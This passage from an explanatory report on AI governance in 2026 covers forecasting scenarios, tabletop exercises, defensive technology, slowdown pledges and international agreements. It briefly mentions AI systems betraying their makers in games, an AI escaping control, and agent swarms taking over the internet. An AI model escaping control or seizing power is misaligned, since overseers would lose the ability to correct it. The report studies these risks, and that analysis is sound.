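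The dates have held up well, and the predicted Chinese lag is about right. The endings depend most on the premise that one company is clearly in front. This has not come true among released models, though a large secret lead remains possible. The endings also depend on events in 2027 and later. The accuracy of the dates is not evidence for the endings, because a forecaster who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about who will control it.

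Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their next scenario, *AI 2040*, on July 9, 2026. It is a recommendation, which they call plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Axios reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI under a "verified slowdown", so no single company or state would gain control.

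Even in this slow scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s in the project's economic model, or roughly 70% a year. The average person's wealth grows by about as much because governments pay everyone a dividend. The public therefore gains only if governments keep paying people whose work they may no longer need.

A reader commenting under the announcement points out a missing option, which is for the United States to take over its AI companies. The reader thinks politicians would have strong reasons to do this if voters feared AI and resented its owners. In that case, the same deal with China could leave the president with far more power than the authors intend. The reader also doubts that American leaders will see AI and China as one problem by 2028, as the plan requires.

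### Common failures

In a bad version of the scenario about the company that automates AI research, the company builds its AI in January 2028, the AI runs the army by March, and the chief executive rules the country by April.

The mistake that changes a scenario's result most is assuming that new AI systems are deployed as soon as they arrive. If the army needs two years to test and buy the systems, and the leading company's rivals catch up in one, those rivals will have equally good AI a year before the army depends on any of it. The leading company's chief executive then has to compete for the contract, and a rival can inspect the product. Hacking is an exception, because the company could use a better system for it on the day the system was ready.

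A badly written scenario also leaves out how other actors would react. Generals don't object, employees don't tell anyone what they know, and the Chinese government just waits. The author can check for this by rereading the scenario from each actor's point of view and marking when that actor would first notice something. If a rival state would notice in February but does nothing until April, the author has to explain why.

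Readers can also mistake one vivid story for a forecast. Sarma and colleagues report the sceptics' complaint that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. If a story needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Its conclusion may still be likely, because other stories can lead to the same outcome. If five different stories with an 11% chance each all ended with the company's leaders in control, that outcome would be more likely than not. An analyst should therefore estimate how likely each winner is across many paths, and use a single story to examine how the steps connect.

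Agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues point out that a few small teams produce the most influential forecasts, that outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce them, and that shared social circles can lead to shared errors. For example, CFG's 20 experts included Tom Davidson, along with Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*. More discussion doesn't reliably settle disagreements either. In one tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI's dangers after months of structured debate.

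Scenarios can also change what they describe. Moore's law, the prediction that chips would improve at a steady rate, became a target for the whole industry. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. If warnings like his persuade governments to slow AI down, the dates in *AI 2027* will be wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

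### Giving the roles to people

An author who writes a scenario alone tends to make the actors do what the plot needs. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the actors and try to get what those actors want, while organisers work out the results of their moves.

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented game of this kind about AI. Teams play governments and AI companies, and decide over several rounds what to develop, what to regulate and whom to work with. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to make the game's world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, company and national interests were hard to reconcile, and unexpected crises could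 change the direction of a game.

These patterns fit the problem of unenforceable promises, but they are weak evidence about how often real agreements would fail. The organisers wrote the rules and also reported their own observations. Players risk nothing real and know the game will end by evening. The 43 games are better evidence that intelligent people can find a particular route to disaster than that governments will take it.

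RAND ran exercises in 2024 on how the United States should respond to AGI. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Two groups can therefore disagree about policy because they assume different timelines. Organisers of any such exercise should tell all participants which capability has arrived, what stage it has reached and how soon rivals will have it.

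The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, and it offers on its *About Us* page to run its exercise for other groups. Players take roles such as the American president, the head of the leading company and the AI systems. The exercise can show where a government runs out of time or information. It can't independently confirm the scenario, because the same group designed both. It also can't show whether real AI would betray its makers, because a person decides what the AI does.

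Organisers could learn more by running two versions of the same game that differ in one detail. Suppose ten groups hear that their rival is three months behind, and ten others hear that it is twelve months behind. If seven of the first ten groups sign an agreement and only three of the second ten do, the belief about the lead may explain the difference. But if the belief had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 18% of the time, so 20 games would not be enough to tell. Most organisers would also struggle to find 20 groups of people who have held the jobs they are playing.

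## Choosing measures that change the order, the speed or the access

It makes sense to sort measures by what they change: the order in which capabilities arrive, who has access to them, the speed of progress, or who controls the leading systems. Which measures help depends on how someone would gain power. Paying for software repairs will help more than slowing the race between AI companies if attackers would gain power because AI finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them, but it will hardly matter if a chief executive would gain power because one company is a year ahead. Most measures also give some power to whoever carries them out.

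### Putting defence first

Bostrom's differential technological development means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. His 2019 wording, quoted in *Differential technology development* (Wen, 2024), adds that it matters when a technology "is developed, by whom, and in what context". So a technology that nobody can stop may still do less harm if it comes a few years later or if someone else gets it first.

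People tried this long before it had a name. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical. This gave weaker states more power, but only temporarily, as the state of Qin had conquered all the others by 221 BC.

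Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022), which recommends delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A tool that repairs software automatically is defensive, because it limits what an AI hacker can do. Training a model to refuse to write attacks is a safety technology, because it changes the dangerous system itself. Solar power is a substitute for coal, because it provides the same benefit with lower emissions. Sandbrink and colleagues renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), but it still requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and someone to be able to change when it arrives. They think both are sometimes possible.

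Delaying a technology is usually harder than speeding one up. *Thinking Out Loud*, a post about safety technologies, quotes a warning that delay may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead the field. Delay therefore works best where power is already concentrated, and it gives the leaders a reason to keep newcomers out.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version in 2023 that relies much more on defence. He calls it d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic". He was worried about concentrated power as well as dangerous technology, and good defences let people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge of them. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against. Many defensive tools can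 also be used to attack, so *Beyond Defensive Technology* looks for technologies that work only when someone is using them for defence. A tool that finds software flaws, but runs only on code its user can prove they own, would come close.

### Whether anyone can steer a general model

Differential development is easier to picture with separate technologies, such as a missile and a missile shield, than with AI. One AI model learns many skills at once, and the skills that help it repair software also help it break into computer systems.

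Holding back a single skill is hard. Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit its hacking ability, but this removed only about a sixth of the model's gain over Kimi K3 on the company's hacking test. Other companies might filter more thoroughly, but a model that is good at coding can still work out a good deal about how to attack code.

It is easier to change when the supporting work gets done than when a model arrives. Suppose a model that can both find and repair flaws will arrive in twelve months. Companies will then need another ten months to build test systems, agree on who may change what, and deliver updates before they can rely on the repairs. Nobody can do much to change when the model arrives, but if a funder pays for the supporting work now, it could be finished by then, and the repairs would start ten months sooner.

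Encryption is the best real example of preparing a defence early. In 2016 the American standards agency began looking for replacements for encryption that quantum computers could break. It published the main ones in 2024, two years before AI found weaknesses in some of the old systems. The designers were preparing for quantum computers and didn't have to predict the threat from AI. But the new encryption protects only those who adopt it, and most organisations still haven't switched.

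Forethought thinks the order of AI's effects may be "pretty malleable". It suggests investing in some technologies ahead of others, and speeding up or slowing down their adoption. It wants coordination and decision tools early, partly so that people have them if AI would otherwise take the silent path to superintelligence. Getting these tools early is more feasible than choosing which skill a general model learns first, because a forecasting tool needs other things besides the model, such as a track record. A government that wants a three-year record before it trusts AI forecasts in 2029 has to start collecting forecasts in 2026, whatever models come later.

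Money alone may not be enough. Nielsen argues that a liberal society has to align its institutions, including the market, with differential development. Companies earn a great deal from better coding models, which are also better at hacking, while unpaid maintainers earn nothing for repairing flaws. Unless someone pays the maintainers or makes software companies liable for flaws, the market will keep favoring advances in hacking over repairs.

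### Giving defenders a head start

If the order in which capabilities arrive can't be changed, whoever has one first can still let defenders use it before attackers get it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time this gives defenders an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Controls on large data centres can therefore limit who reaches the frontier, but they can't permanently keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone else.

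She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The rules would become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although weapons-makers depended on a physical material that is hard to get.

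The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. Toner would start it earlier with better forecasts and end it later with limited delays to release. She would use the time for work such as training the operators of power grids and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this work needs no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI systems.

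Now suppose a company has a working flaw-finder on November 1 and gives it to defenders on January 1. They need nine months to repair the most important systems, so they finish on October 1. Rivals catch up seven months after January 1, on August 1, and some of them publish their models. The remaining flaws are exposed for two months. The company could close the gap in three ways:

| Option | What has to change | Company's exclusive window | Who gains |
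|---|---|---|---|
| Start access earlier | Defenders get the model on November 1 | 9 months, as before | The chosen defenders, and the company that chooses them |
| Fix faster | Defenders make 29% more repairs each month | 9 months, as before | Everyone who uses the software |
| Slow diffusion | Rivals catch up on October 1 | 11 months | The company, and any government that holds its rivals back |

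Starting earlier takes little money, but the company would hand over a model it had barely tested, and more people could leak it. A leak that helped rivals catch up two months sooner would cancel the benefit. Fixing faster spreads the gains most widely, but it takes money and skilled people and gets harder with delay. If the extra staff arrive on April 1, they have four months to do six months of work, so the pace has to rise by 50% instead of 29%. Slowing diffusion requires every capable rival to cooperate, including foreign ones, and it gives the company two more months with a power nobody else has.

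Combining the options is easier than relying on one. If defenders get the model on December 1 and make 12.5% more repairs a month, they finish on August 1 without anyone holding back rivals. With neither change, a steady pace leaves 22% of the work unfinished when rivals catch up. Defenders should also repair the most dangerous flaws first, because it matters a lot which flaws remain.

The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws after Project Glasswing was far too large for a short delay to clear. At the pace maintainers kept up until November, they would have patched about 200 of the nearly 4,500 flaws in two more months. If they had worked as fast as the business customers Anthropic described in May, they could have cleared the list in about two months, even with new reports coming in. Volunteers can't simply match that rate, but the comparison shows that more money would do the most good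 by helping maintainers patch faster.

Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be long enough. A new technique might suddenly improve the hacking abilities of models that anyone can already download, or several threats might arrive together. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. If the AI itself escapes control, the danger may begin with the first holder, before the buffer can help.

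### Slowing down and spending a lead

Slowing AI progress gives every institution more time, including those that nobody had identified as defenders. The idea gained unexpected support on September 12, 2026, when, within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown that day, warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

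Support was far from universal. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to continue at full speed. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Later that month, he brought executives together to sign an agreement, but it focused mainly on self-regulation.

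A company that slows down alone loses some of its lead. If it works at a fraction s of its normal pace for T months while its rivals carry on, its lead shrinks by (1 − s) × T months. A six-month lead therefore allows a complete stop for six months or half speed for a year. Suppose a company with that lead normally spends 10% of its research effort on safety. It could raise the share to 55% for a year, which would halve the effort left for making AI more capable. If progress falls in proportion, the company does more than five times as much safety research as usual and ends the year level with its rivals. It would then no longer have exclusive access to the most capable AI, which would reduce the risk of a takeover by its leaders.

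The usual objection to a pause is that rivals will catch up, and the figures from 2026 strongly support it. The lead among the top American companies changes within weeks, so one company pausing alone could stop for only a few weeks without falling behind. If they all paused together, they might have about five months, judging by how long Kimi took to match Mythos 5 at hacking. The clauses in their policies about relaxing safeguards show that the companies know this.

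But catching up is easier than overtaking. During a pause, a rival that mostly copies would catch up quickly because the leader's methods would no longer be changing, then slow down once it had nothing left to copy, while one that does its own research would overtake the leader. Whether a pause would give China the lead therefore depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on American work. Moonshot may rely on it a good deal if, as the White House alleges, it trained on Fable's answers.

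Another reply is that the work would continue in secret. A company could stop releasing models but keep training them. At Anthropic's recent pace, six months of this would open a gap of about 14 points between what its leaders have and what the public can see. The pause would then make a takeover easier. A useful slowdown therefore has to cover training and internal use, and someone outside the company has to check how it uses its computing power.

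Progress might also jump when a pause ends. One explanation for OpenAI's sudden improvement in early 2026 is that it came from a two-year backlog of research. If that is right, companies that kept collecting chips and ideas during a pause could cancel out much of the delay within months of its end. A slowdown that also limits new data centres would prevent some of this catching up, but it costs far more.

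None of this has shown in the release dates so far. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both out within ten weeks of the September announcement. The companies had probably begun the work earlier, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the announcement, but outsiders have no way to tell.

### From voluntary promises to common rules

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made much the same point four days after the announcement. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his warning that voluntary pauses won't work if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. At the Security Council a week later, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*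 (2026). He also proposed ways for states to evaluate the most capable models and verify what others do. A narrow ban is easier to agree on because no major power has to give up its place in the race, but for the same reason it does little to change who wins.

The commitments in the Paris Call of November 9 go further, at least as written. In the text, given in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to build ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". That covers the secret work that a pause on releases would miss. Developers also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and the governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

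However, the text contains no rule for when a company must use the shutdown switch. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it also sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. By November 23, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, and he argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. That requirement would give the Call some force, but it would also give power to countries with large markets, which developers need access to, and very little to countries with small ones.

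At a summit in Barbados that day, Guterres also called for countries to develop a global framework within a year, with common safety measures, shared approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Although a year is fast for the United Nations, it is slow compared with AI progress. If the next dangerous capability spreads in seven months, as the ability to hack did, one that arrived on the day of his speech would be widely available five months before the deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to complete the framework.

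The countries that most want common rules are mostly not the ones whose compliance is most needed. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China joined a September call for oversight of the most powerful systems. A framework without them couldn't slow the leaders down, but it could still standardise tests and incident reports, which would help governments recognise a dangerous lead.

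### One project, several companies or a joint effort

Who controls the leading systems affects all the other choices, because a government can't share access to systems it doesn't control or use a lead that someone else holds. The table compares three arrangements on the main risks. The ratings for the national project and for competing companies draw partly on Barnett and Scher, whose international option is a halt rather than a joint project.

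| Arrangement | Concentrated power | Racing | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | High: the head of government or the project's leaders could control the only leading AI | Less at home, but more between states | Low: one set of safeguards, and fewer copies to steal |
| Several competing companies | Lower while leads are short | High, at home and abroad | High: criminals use whichever company has the weakest safeguards |
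| International project | Lower for any one state, but high for the project itself if no rival can check it | Low among members, if none runs a secret project of its own | Low, though every extra member could leak the model |

Barnett and Scher write that a national project would have to, among other things, turn its lead into a decisive advantage over other countries and avoid a power grab at home. The first goal makes the second harder, because the larger the advantage abroad, the more an official gains by seizing control of the project. Merging the companies also removes the rivals that could have inspected the project's AI. A national project makes most sense for someone who fears theft and terrorism far more than their own government.

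Competing companies are better at limiting one another's power than at restraining themselves. A careful company loses sales to a careless one, so relying on competition also requires outside safety rules that apply to all of them.

An international project would address states' fear of falling behind, since each member would share in the result, but it would be difficult to get one working in time. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the United States, China and Russia are building with others, signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor is still not running. The choice of voting rules also carries risks. If every member has a veto, one government can block a safety measure, and if a majority can decide, a few governments could take over the project by voting together.

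Based on the evidence as of late 2026, having several companies develop AI under strict outside inspection looks like the safest protection against concentrated power, because no company is far enough ahead to dominate the others. Inspection is also useful whatever comes later, because a joint slowdown and an international project would both require states to check what is happening in each other's data centres. Building that ability now doesn't commit anyone to either option.

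### Matching the measure to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Measure | Cost | Who gains | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous skill will arrive before people can defend against it | Pay early for defences and for getting them into use | Money, some of it spent on the wrong threat | People who would otherwise be exposed, and makers of defensive tools | Defences exist, but few organisations adopt them |
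| Governments will have decision tools long before the public | Fund public versions and start their accuracy records now | Public money, and help for rivals abroad | Voters, small states and opposition parties | Only ministries and large companies use the best tools |
| Repairs take longer than rivals need to catch up | Give defenders earlier access and pay for faster repairs | Risk of leaks, and skilled people's time | Chosen defenders first, then users | The backlog grows each month |
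| One company is more than a year ahead | Inspect its internal models, and give rivals or the public access | Trade secrets, and more risk of misuse | Rivals, customers and inspectors | The gap between internal and public models widens |
| Change is outrunning courts and legislatures | Agree on a slowdown that covers training and internal use | Later medicines and growth | Existing institutions and trailing companies | Releases stop, but data centres use as much power as before |
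| A state expects to fall behind for good | Limit both sides and let each inspect the other, before the balance shifts | The leader gives up part of its lead | The trailing state, and anyone a war would harm | Either side refuses inspections or hides its data centres |
| One office could control all the leading AI | Split control between companies, courts and legislatures | Slower decisions in an emergency | The public and rival branches of government | The same supplier or official can block every correction |

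Denying chips to the leader is left out here because it suits only cases where a follower controls something the leader needs. It also usually failed in Sytsma's simulations once the technology gap had become self-reinforcing.

Several of these measures are available only at certain times. A leader will accept inspections more easily while it is unsure of winning, and legislators can split control of military AI only while the people they might offend still need the legislators' votes. Repairs, however, can still do some good if they start late.

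### When wide and narrow access conflict

Someone who fears criminals will want narrow access to a capability, and someone who fears the company that holds it will want wide access. The table's recommendations therefore conflict for anyone who fears both. Guterres described the concentration of power in companies when he said in Barbados that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

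In most cases, access should depend on whether defenders can use the same capability to protect themselves. A system that finds software flaws helps software owners once they have had time to fix them, so access can be narrow for some months and then wide. Biological viruses have no such quick fix, so access to a system that designs them should stay narrow for as long as that works, while governments improve screening and medical defences for when it stops working. Tools for forecasting or for checking a government's claims should be made widely available at once, since most of the danger comes from only one side having them.

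Access also includes computing power, not just permission to use a model. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Such a pool wouldn't let a small state compete with the leading companies, but the state could use it to test their models in its own languages and to run downloadable ones if Washington cut off its access again.

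Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, also wants buyers to be able to block a model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. This would protect a country from a harmful system but give it no say over systems used elsewhere. It also wouldn't have helped America's allies in June, when they lost access to models they wanted to keep.

If access has to be narrow, rules can limit the gatekeeper's power. The restriction can end on a set date unless someone renews it, the criteria for access can be public, and excluded hospitals or banks can appeal to somebody other than the company. In June, a bank that wasn't on the US government's list for Mythos 5 had no criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to.
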